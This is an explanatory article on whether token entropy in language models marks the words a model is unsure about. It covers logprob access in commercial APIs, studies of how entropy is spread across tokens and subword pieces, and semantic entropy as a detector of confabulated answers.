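# Token-level uncertainty in language models: does entropy show which words a model is unsure about?

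## How a language model's uncertainty is measured at each position

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses everything written so far to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next, adds one piece to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. At some steps one piece has nearly all of the probability, and at others the probability is spread over dozens. A developer can measure that spread at every step and underline the words where it is wide, hoping that these are the words the model is unsure about and a reader should check. Whether they are depends on what the spread measures.

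### From a distribution to a text

A language model processes text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps from prompt to output. Software splits the text into tokens, the model's layers turn these into vectors of numbers, and a final step, the softmax, converts the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates each token's raw score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so every probability is above zero and together they add up to 1. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution, and they apply to one position, given all the text before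 it.

Suppose the text so far is "The museum opens at", and the model gives 0.7 to "nine", 0.2 to "ten" and 0.1 to "noon". (A real distribution would also give every other token a small probability.) Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, "nine". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "noon" about one time in ten. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the extended text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the probability of a whole output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The finished sentence doesn't show the other candidates or any of the probabilities, so a reader who sees "nine" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.98 or 0.4.

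### Entropy and surprisal

Token entropy condenses the distribution at position $t$ into one number. It is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid \text{earlier text}) \, \log_2 p(v \mid \text{earlier text})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally probable. The maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 16.6 bits for 100,000 tokens.

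Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the token that actually appears in the text. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. Here is the arithmetic for the museum sentence and an invented second one.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Share of the entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
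| The museum opens at | nine | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.360 |
| | ten | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.464 |
| | noon | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.332 |
| Paris is the capital of | France | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| | the | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.066 |
| | fashion | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.066 |

The shares add up to an entropy of 1.16 bits for the museum and 0.16 bits for Paris. Entropy is easier to interpret when converted to the number of equally probable options that would produce it. This number is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, or about 2.2 for the museum and 1.1 for Paris.

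If the model samples "fashion", as it will about once in a hundred tries, that word's surprisal is 6.64 bits, while the entropy at its position is still 0.16 bits. Of these two words, a tool that underlines tokens with a surprisal above 1 bit would mark only "fashion", and a tool that underlines positions with an entropy above 1 bit would mark only "nine". "Paris is the capital of fashion" is a fine sentence, so the high surprisal does not indicate an error here. Entropy is calculated from the probabilities before a token is chosen, so it would be 0.16 bits whichever token was sampled. "A high-entropy word" is shorthand for a word at a high-entropy position.

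Under greedy decoding, a token's surprisal cannot exceed the entropy at its position, because the model always writes the token with the smallest surprisal and entropy is the average surprisal. An improbable token at a low-entropy position therefore cannot occur in greedy output, though it can occur in sampled text or when a model scores text written by a person or another model. The two measures can still differ under greedy decoding. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, its surprisal is 1 bit. The entropy is also 1 bit if a single other token has the remaining probability, but it is nearly 6 bits if a thousand other tokens share it equally.

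### Temperature and short lists

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. The software divides every raw score by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$, the museum probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 1.16 bits to 0.51. At $T = 2$, they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.47 bits. Temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking, so the greedy choice stays the same.

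The same model at the same position can have an entropy of 0.51, 1.16 or 1.47 bits depending on the temperature, even though its knowledge of museums is the same in all three cases. Temperature therefore affects both comparisons between entropies and the choice of a threshold for underlining words. A temperature of 1 is the natural reference because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

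A second distortion comes from incomplete data. The formula requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but commercial interfaces that provide probabilities return only a handful per position. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who use Google's Gemini models, describes an interface that returns log probabilities ("logprobs"), which are natural logarithms, for the token the model wrote and for the top 1 to 20 candidates. In the guide's example, the model classifies a restaurant review. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which convert to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. These add up to about 0.99, so about 1% of the probability lies on tokens outside the list.

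The three listed tokens contribute 0.12 bits to the entropy. The true entropy is about 0.19 bits if the missing 1% of probability sits on as few tokens as the ranking permits, and about 0.34 bits if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000. The short list may therefore miss well over half of the entropy, though in this example the entropy is low either way.

The approximation is least reliable where the entropy is highest. If a thousand tokens are equally probable, the true entropy is 9.97 bits, but a list of twenty covers only 2% of the probability. Rescaling those twenty probabilities to add up to 1 gives 4.32 bits, the maximum for any list of that length. Adding up their entropy terms without rescaling gives 0.20 bits, which looks like near-certainty. It therefore helps to at least check how much probability the list leaves out.

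### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can compute exact entropies. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, includes an estimator that returns one entropy for each position (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy*). It works only with "whitebox" models, whose internals the user can access. Even with open models, the serving software can limit which scores are available. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the forum of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the company's text-generation server does not normally return the scores of all tokens at each step, and a list of the top few serves as an approximation.

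Whether developers can get log probabilities from a commercial model depends on the model and sometimes on its settings. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, as supporting neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to drop the log-probability parameters unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not. Among these models, log probabilities are therefore available only for answers written without reasoning first. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 17, and OpenAI's entry announcing them does not mention log probabilities.

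A parameter that the documentation permits may still fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the written token, but a request for two or more alternatives ended in a server error. Another user later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini. The logprob of the written token is enough to compute its surprisal, but not the entropy. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for twenty alternatives works with GPT-4.1 nano, an older model.

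Google has reduced access to log probabilities. Dong's guide announced the feature in July 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but later Gemini models do not have it, if posts on the company's developer forum are a good guide. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that the newer models returned no log probabilities, although 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models", but it does not show whether its author works for Google. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that used to work and then began to produce an error. One of them also lost access on 2.5, which conflicts with J_Kvt's account, so it is unclear whether the 2.5 models still return log probabilities.

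### What "unsure about a word" could mean

The claim that a high-entropy position marks a word the model is unsure about contains two premises:

- If the entropy at a position is high, the model is unsure about the word it writes there.
- If the entropy is low, the model is sure of the word.

Marking high-entropy words as doubtful assumes that marked words are likely to be wrong and that unmarked words are likely to be right. Either assumption can be false while the other holds. Readers waste time checking correct words if the first is false. If the second is false, some errors go unmarked, and the lack of a mark may make readers less likely to catch them.

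Dong's guide calls logprobs "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and recommends sending a classification to a human reviewer when the top two logprobs are close, or accepting it only when the top probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. Other researchers distinguish confidence from uncertainty. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's prediction, which has no true value to check it against, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct, which can be checked against the facts. Shorinwa and colleagues note that some researchers tie confidence to the particular output and uncertainty to the prediction as a whole, while many others use the two words interchangeably. Entropy measures dispersion by definition, but whether it also measures confidence has to be tested empirically.

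The question is hard to answer partly because "unsure about a word" has at least four meanings. The museum's opening time can illustrate all of them.

1. *Which token.* The probability divides between "nine" and "9". The hour is the same either way.
2. *Which meaning.* The probability divides between "nine" and "ten", which tell a visitor different things. Semantic entropy, a measure that first groups outputs with the same meaning, aims at this kind of doubt.
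3. *Which fact.* The model gives weight to both hours because its training never supplied the right one. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. If the museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Sundays, the same division can appear with no fact missing, and the uncertainty is then aleatoric.
4. *Whether it is right.* The model puts 0.98 on "nine" and the museum opens at ten.

Token entropy directly measures uncertainty about the choice between tokens, and it is related to the other three senses of uncertainty only through that choice. Evidence about one sense does not support a claim about another without further argument. Each sense can be tested separately, for example by grouping answers by meaning or comparing a word with a reference.

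Researchers also have to choose how much text each score covers. LM-Polygraph's code includes a second measure that averages entropy over the whole response, so it can't show which words are uncertain. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that single-token entropy is noisy in models that reason about text and images. Punctuation and function words often dominate it, and words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they signal an important turn in the argument. Averaging over windows of four to eight consecutive tokens detected the critical points of the reasoning better than single positions did, while windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal. However, the aim was to find places where a line of reasoning could branch, and the same windows may be too wide to locate a wrong date.

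The usual measure of how well a score such as entropy detects wrong words is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random wrong word scores higher than a random right one. If two wrong words have entropies of 2.0 and 0.3 bits and two right words have 1.0 and 0.1, the wrong word has the higher entropy in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

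The usefulness of an underline depends on how common errors are, which the AUROC does not take into account. For example, a score with an AUROC of 0.8 can have a threshold that underlines 80% of the wrong words and 20% of the correct ones. In a 1,000-word text with 20 wrong words, that threshold would underline 16 wrong words and 196 correct ones.

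## Completions with high and low entropy, and how tokens map to words

The entropy at a position depends largely on how much the earlier text constrains the next token. If a model has just written "New" in a story about the Brooklyn subway, "York" probably has almost all of the probability. If it has just ended a sentence, hundreds of words could begin the next one, so the entropy is higher. The model doesn't necessarily lack knowledge in either case. But sometimes the probability is split because the model has learned two conflicting claims, and a reader would want to see those high-entropy positions marked.

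### A half-known number

An official survey in 2016 measured Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, at 1,611 metres, but some websites give its height as 1,622. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post from around the start of 2025, shows how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, continued the text "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is".

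The completion was "1,611m". The model wrote "1" and the comma as separate tokens, and the two conflicting heights both start this way, so they first differ at the next token. There, "611" had a probability of 75.29%, "622" had 23.68% and the third candidate, "613", had 0.13%. "611" and "622" contribute 0.80 bits to the entropy. The remaining 1% of the probability adds roughly 0.1 to 0.2 bits, depending on how many tokens share it.

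A mark here would fall on the digits that need checking, although the model happened to write the right ones. According to the post, the training data contained both heights and the model learned both. That is plausible, but the author could not inspect OpenAI's data. The entropy is fairly modest, so a tool that underlines positions above 1 bit would probably leave the height unmarked.

GPT-4o, a later model, gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" 0.7%, an entropy of 0.06 bits. In 500 samples at a temperature of 1, it wrote 1,611 in 494 and 1,622 in the other six. When the author put the irrelevant sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the same text, "622" rose to 67.9% and "611" fell to 32.1%. The entropy was then 0.91 bits, and greedy decoding would write the outdated height. The bank balance did not change Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer, but that model gave 1,622 when the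 author asked for a table of Australian states and their highest elevations. A low entropy therefore applies to one position in one text, and the model may be much less likely to give the same answer under another prompt.

### Positions that the earlier text has settled

At many positions, the model has already written the first part of a long word, and few endings are possible. Fixed phrases also limit what can follow. After "as a matter of", few words other than "fact" are likely. A closing bracket is almost certain once the phrase inside the brackets is complete.

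Entropy can also be low when a model copies from its input. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020) examines PEGASUS and BART, two models that summarise news articles. It compares pairs of adjacent words in the summaries that also appear in the article with pairs that don't. On CNN/Daily Mail, a data set whose human-written summaries reuse much of the article's wording, the median entropy was 1.4 bits for pairs from the article and 3.3 bits for new pairs. On XSum, where the summaries paraphrase more, the medians were 1.7 and 2.5 bits. These figures are converted from natural logarithms. They cover only the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so the full values would be somewhat higher.

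These summarisers are old, but the paper's examples are still instructive. One model took "16 felony counts" from the article, and the three words had entropies of about 0.10, 0.07 and 0.01 bits. The clause "who has not been identified", describing a driver, averaged 3.2 bits. An error in the number of charges would be more serious, but the number has far lower entropy because the model found it in the article. Its entropy would be just as low if the article had the number wrong. The bank balance may have affected GPT-4o in a similar way, by putting 1,622 in the text for it to copy.

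A model can also continue a text that it has effectively memorised. In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) ran SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a very small model, on the opening of the United States Declaration of Independence. The mean entropy was 1.70, and it rose to 6.33 when they reversed the word order. The paper's formulas imply natural logarithms, so this is a rise from about 2.5 to 9.1 bits. Reversal kept the same words but removed both the grammar and the familiar sequence, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. In the original text, the low-entropy positions held mostly common words and words that the grammar constrained.

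### Positions that are still open

Xu and colleagues found that entropy was highest at the start of a sentence and lowest at its end. On CNN/Daily Mail it fell below 2.9 bits once the model had written the first fifth of the sentence. On XSum it did not drop much until the last fifth. Their explanation is that a summariser first has to select something to say. On CNN/Daily Mail this usually meant picking a sentence of the article, and after a few words the model could copy the rest. Entropy also tended to rise where a new grammatical phrase began, because the model could choose among many constructions there or leave the phrase out.

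A free choice of adjective can produce a higher entropy than a disputed fact. Suppose a story continues "It was a" and eight adjectives, such as "quiet", "cold" and "grey", are equally probable. The entropy is 3 bits, about three times the entropy for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, but none of the eight would be an error. A tool that sorts positions from highest to lowest entropy would list the adjective above the height.

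*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a program that colours each token by its probability and lists the alternatives. Berry asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o about *Cybernetics and Ghosts*, an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. At the 26th token of Gemini's answer, the distribution had an entropy of 2.315 bits, equivalent to about five equally probable options, and the token it wrote had a probability of only 11.76%. At the 26th token of GPT-4o's answer, the entropy was 1.567 bits, equivalent to about three options, and the token it wrote had a probability of 49.27%.

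Berry takes the figures to show that the models were "not equally uncertain at the same moment". But the two answers may differ in the 25 tokens before that point, and each distribution depends on the text before it, which weakens the comparison. Neither entropy value shows whether the model was choosing between claims about Calvino or between ways to phrase one claim. Ahmed and colleagues likewise caution that, in their own tool, high entropy may reflect genuine ambiguity and low entropy does not guarantee a correct output.

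### How entropy is spread over a text

Most positions have almost no entropy. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They computed the entropy at more than a million positions in its responses, at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at 20%.

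Wang and colleagues chose the 20% figure by setting their threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, so there need not be a natural break at that point. The threshold's value, 0.672, is more informative, and it is surprisingly low. The paper does not state the base of its logarithm. If it is natural, 0.672 converts to 0.97 bits, slightly less than the entropy of a coin flip, and a tool that underlines everything above 1 bit would mark a little under a fifth of the tokens in a text like this. If the base is 2, the threshold is lower still.

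Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The hundred tokens with the highest averages were mostly words that connect one step of an argument to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "given". The tokens with the lowest averages were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. A word with a high average can still have low entropy in particular places, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that "however" can have very low entropy.

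Wang and colleagues call such connecting words forking tokens because they can affect what comes next, although they can hardly be false in the way that a date can. To test how much these tokens matter, the researchers set one temperature for positions above the entropy threshold and another for positions below it. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions reduced the AIME scores much more than lowering it only at low-entropy ones. Raising it at the low-entropy positions could turn the output into nonsense, which suggests that those positions have few acceptable continuations.

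In the paper's main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, in which software checks the answers and rewards correct ones, but they used only the highest-entropy fifth of the tokens to update each model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 63.54% on the 2024 AIME with this method, compared with 55.83% when they used every token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was about one point.

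The high-entropy positions changed little during such training. In responses from a trained 14-billion-parameter model, the original and trained models agreed on 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy, compared with 20% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven pattern to pretraining and to the demands of fluent language, which leave few plausible tokens at most positions. That fits the examples above, but the figures from Wang and colleagues come from mathematical reasoning, and an essay or a conversation may well have a larger share of high-entropy positions.

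### Words, digits and the difficulty of the question

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, extended this kind of analysis to five reasoning models: two from the Qwen3 family, two from Google's Gemma 4 family, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The models answered AIME problems and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, producing about 660,000 responses. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tokens by the characters they contain and used several measures of certainty, one of which is entropy with the sign reversed. Here are the mean entropies, converted to bits.

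| Type of token | Average of the five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Word-like text | 0.77 | 0.39 to 1.28 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.61 |
| Mathematical symbols and variables | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.43 |
| Tokens with digits | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The calculation uses only the top twenty candidates, so the full entropies are higher. Even so, word-like tokens had the highest entropy of the four types in every combination of model and test.

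Digits probably have such low entropy because a worked solution keeps repeating numbers from the question and from its own earlier lines. A few digits can still have high entropy when the average is 0.07 bits, such as those in the height of Mount Bartle Frere. But a single threshold for the whole text will mark words much more often than numbers, although a wrong number may do a reader more harm. Finding out whether numbers are also wrong less often requires text with labelled errors.

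Zhou and colleagues then averaged certainty over each response and tested how well the average identifies which of two questions a model answers correctly more often, and which of two responses to the same question is the correct one. Guessing succeeds half the time on both tasks. Average entropy succeeded in 66.4% of the comparisons between questions, but in only 53.2% of those between responses. The second figure is above 50% mainly because of one model, Gemma 4-E4B, which reached 66.6%. The other four scored between 48% and 51%.

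Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never answered correctly, because these count only in the comparison between questions. Without them, entropy's success rate in that comparison fell from 66.4% to 60.8%, still above the 53.2% for comparing responses. Another measure, the difference between the scores of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token, did better than entropy on both tasks, at 74.0% for questions and 61.5% for responses. When both tasks used the same questions, that measure's advantage on questions over responses was no longer statistically clear.

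A score can have a high AUROC over many questions without separating right from wrong responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a certainty of one. One response to the second question is right, and all ten have a certainty of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 for each question separately, because all ten responses to a question have the same certainty. Their own data have a milder form of this problem. Average entropy had an AUROC of 0.707 when they pooled all the responses, but about 99% of the pairs behind such a figure compare responses to different questions. When both responses were to the same question, average entropy ranked them correctly in 50.9% of pairs.

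The results also depended on which part of the response was measured. Entropy over the first 1,000 tokens was better at separating questions (70.8%) than entropy over the whole response. Entropy over the last 1,000 tokens was best at separating right from wrong responses to the same question (58.9%). All of these figures are based on entropy averaged over long stretches of text, so they don't measure how well marks on single words work. But they suggest that a response full of high-entropy positions is better evidence of a hard question than of a wrong answer.

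### Why the first piece carries most of the entropy

Many words are split into several tokens, and Zhou and colleagues measured entropy separately for the pieces of such words. These are the mean entropies in bits, again calculated from the top twenty candidate tokens.

| Length of word | First piece | Second piece | Third piece | Fourth piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 0.65 | 0.07 | | |
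| Three pieces | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.05 | |
| Four pieces | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The first piece has about 90% of the total entropy in two-piece words and 77% in four-piece words. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first piece helps to select the word, while the later ones complete its spelling or grammatical form. Average entropy does not always fall from one piece to the next, since in four-piece words it is slightly higher for the last piece than for the third.

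Zhou and colleagues left out the later pieces of words, which hold little besides spelling, when averaging entropy over whole responses. This raised the success rate in separating right from wrong responses by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average, and lowered it on GPQA-Diamond.

The pattern has exceptions, which matter because they often involve names. Suppose a model is about to write a surname. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the piece "Mc" and 0.2 to "Smith", and after "Mc" it gives 0.5 each to "Donald" and "Kenzie". The entropy is 0.72 bits at the first piece and 1 bit at the second. A tool that checks only the first piece would understate the model's uncertainty about the surname.

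The exact relation between the entropy of the first piece and that of the whole word is:

$$H(\text{word}) = H(\text{first piece}) + \sum_{f} p(f)\, H(\text{rest of word} \mid f)$$

The sum runs over every possible first piece $f$. Entropy is never negative, so the word's entropy is at least as high as that of its first piece. The surname's entropy is 0.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.52 bits. Calculating it directly from the probabilities of the three surnames (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) gives the same number.

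Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because tokens can form an unlimited number of words. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, estimated it by Monte Carlo sampling. At each position, they had GPT2-small, an early language model, generate 512 next words, added up the surprisal of each word's tokens, and averaged the 512 totals. This works because entropy is average surprisal, for words as well as for tokens.

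Clark and colleagues also had to decide where a word ends. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the space between two words is part of the token that follows it, so a token such as "Mc" or "Smith" doesn't show whether the word is complete. They treated the combined probability of all tokens that begin with a space as the probability that the word ends there.

In a collection of English stories, the sampled word entropy was higher than the first-token entropy for each of the ten most frequent parts of speech. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives are split into several tokens. First-token entropy therefore understates uncertainty more for some kinds of words than for others, and may understate it most for the names and technical terms that a reader would want to check.

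Clark and colleagues studied how long people take to read a word, and did not look for errors. Across all their reading data, sampled word entropy improved predictions of reading time more than first-token entropy did. Results for individual data sets were mixed, and first-token entropy did significantly better on two of the eight measures. Sampling took about 30 seconds per sentence and some 350 GB of memory, even with a small model.

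### How to combine the pieces of a word

Combining the entropies at the tokens the model wrote into one score takes less compute. The obvious rules are the sum, the mean and the maximum. These can give completely different results, as in this example with invented entropies.

| Word | Entropy of each piece (bits) | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fitz·roy | 1.4, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
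| Kow·any·ama | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Kowanyama has the highest sum, "great" the highest mean and Fitzroy the highest maximum. A tool that underlined only the highest-scoring word would therefore underline a different one under each rule.

The sum comes closest to word entropy. In the surname example, it is 1.72 bits if the model writes "McDonald" or "McKenzie" and 0.72 if it writes "Smith". Weighted by how often each name occurs, these sums average 1.52 bits, which is the word entropy. But long words tend to get higher sums simply because they have more pieces. The mean tends to be lower for long words, because the later pieces usually have little entropy and pull the average down. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average sum rises from 0.72 bits for two-piece words to 1.01 for four-piece words, while the average mean falls from 0.36 to 0.25. The maximum reveals a single uncertain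 piece wherever it is in the word, but it doesn't distinguish a word with one uncertain piece from a word with three.

A number's entropy depends on the rule for combining its tokens' entropies and on how the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, divides the number. The three candidates for the end of Mount Bartle Frere's height are "611", "622" and "613". If their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and the "1" and the comma before them have no entropy, then with "611" as one token the height has a sum and a maximum of 0.81 bits and a mean of 0.27. If every digit is its own token instead, the "6" is certain, the next digit has an entropy of 0.79 bits because it separates 1,622 from the other two, and the final "1" has 0.02. The sum and the maximum barely change, but the mean drops to 0.16 bits, even though the model gives each height the same probability as before.

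## Doubt about wording and doubt about meaning

Entropy is calculated from token probabilities, so two tokens that mean the same thing count as two alternatives, whichever rule a developer uses to combine the pieces of a word. This is the main objection to treating a high-entropy position as a word the model is unsure about.

Suppose a model has written "The film was" in a review and gives "great", "wonderful", "superb" and "excellent" a probability of 0.25 each. The token entropy is 2 bits. All four words are praise, so the verdict is certain and the entropy over verdicts is zero. Suppose instead that a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each. The token entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy over cities, because each token names a different city.

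The adjective, a harmless choice of wording, again has higher entropy than the capital, just as the adjective had higher entropy than the height in the Mount Bartle Frere example. An entropy threshold can therefore mark the adjective alone or both words, but not the capital alone.

### How semantic entropy works

Merging synonyms at each position before calculating the entropy does not solve this problem when two phrasings differ by more than a word. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". "France" and "Paris" are not synonyms, and the shared meaning is clear only from the complete sentences.

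Kuhn and colleagues therefore compare whole answers. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. A second language model judges this. It sees the question along with the answers, because the single word "Paris" entails nothing on its own.
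3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the group totals.

In symbols, with $c$ for a group and $s$ for an answer in it:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log_2 p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s)$$

The paper illustrates the formula with three answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an ordinary entropy of 1.36 bits. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", grouping changes nothing, so the semantic entropy is also 1.36 bits. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge, so the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

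A real model can give far more answers than anyone can list, so the calculation has to use a sample of them. Here are five invented sampled answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Sample | Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | 0.30 | A |
| 2 | It's Canberra | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | Sydney | 0.10 | B |
| 4 | The capital is Canberra | 0.08 | A |
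| 5 | Sydney is the capital | 0.02 | B |

The algorithm takes the samples in order and compares each one with the first answer in each existing group until it finds a match. Sample 1 starts group A, and sample 2 joins it because the two entail each other. Sample 3 contradicts sample 1, so it starts group B. Sample 4 matches sample 1 and joins group A. Sample 5 doesn't match sample 1 but does match sample 3, so it joins group B. This takes five comparisons, while checking every pair would take ten.

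Group A has a total probability of 0.48 and group B has 0.12. The five samples cover 0.60 of the model's probability, so we divide both totals by 0.60 to get 0.8 and 0.2. This gives a semantic entropy of 0.72 bits. Without grouping, the same five answers have an entropy of 1.91 bits, so well over half of that entropy came from phrasing.

The rescaling follows *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which made the method widely known. Kuhn and colleagues instead average the surprisal of the groups, weighting every group equally, so the two papers' scores are not on the same scale. Farquhar and colleagues also replace each answer's log probability with its average per token, because otherwise a long answer has a low probability just because of its length.

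Their paper adds a simpler variant, discrete semantic entropy, which ignores the probabilities and counts the samples in each group. Three of the five answers above are in group A and two in group B, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. With many samples, the shares approach the groups' true probabilities. Five samples give only rough estimates, but anyone who can ask a model the same question five times can calculate them.

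### How well it predicts wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested their measure on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The models answered about 8,000 trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions on a paragraph in the prompt (CoQA). An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The closest baseline was the entropy of the same samples without grouping, again with log probabilities averaged per token.

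Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five data sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. Each model had to answer in one brief sentence. GPT-3.5 judged whether two answers meant the same, and GPT-4 judged whether an answer was correct.

| Study | Test | AUROC without grouping | AUROC of semantic entropy |
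|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT with 30 billion parameters, TriviaQA | 0.802 | 0.828 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT with 30 billion parameters, CoQA | 0.753 | 0.767 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Average of 30 pairings of model and data set | 0.691 | 0.790 |

Grouping answers by meaning brought a small gain in Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 study and a large one in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 study. The sentence-length answers in the later study probably explain part of the difference, because a sentence leaves more room for rephrasing than the short phrases typical of TriviaQA. The sampling temperature may explain some of the rest. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, whereas Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 was best for both measures and warned that 1 considerably weakens the ungrouped baseline.

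Much of the signal comes from disagreement among the samples. In the 2023 study, ten samples on TriviaQA contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong, compared with 1.89 when it was right. The number of distinct meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79, close to semantic entropy's 0.83.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Semantic Energy* that a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample has a semantic entropy of zero. The AUROC of 0.790 counts these consistent errors too, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

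Later results are lower. Ma and colleagues measured semantic entropy on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using one Chinese and one English set of questions. The four AUROCs ranged from 0.696 to 0.774. Their own measure, which keeps the grouping but replaces probabilities with the raw scores from before the softmax, reached 0.748 to 0.810. They had a reason to favor their own measure, but even on these figures semantic entropy is clearly better than guessing.

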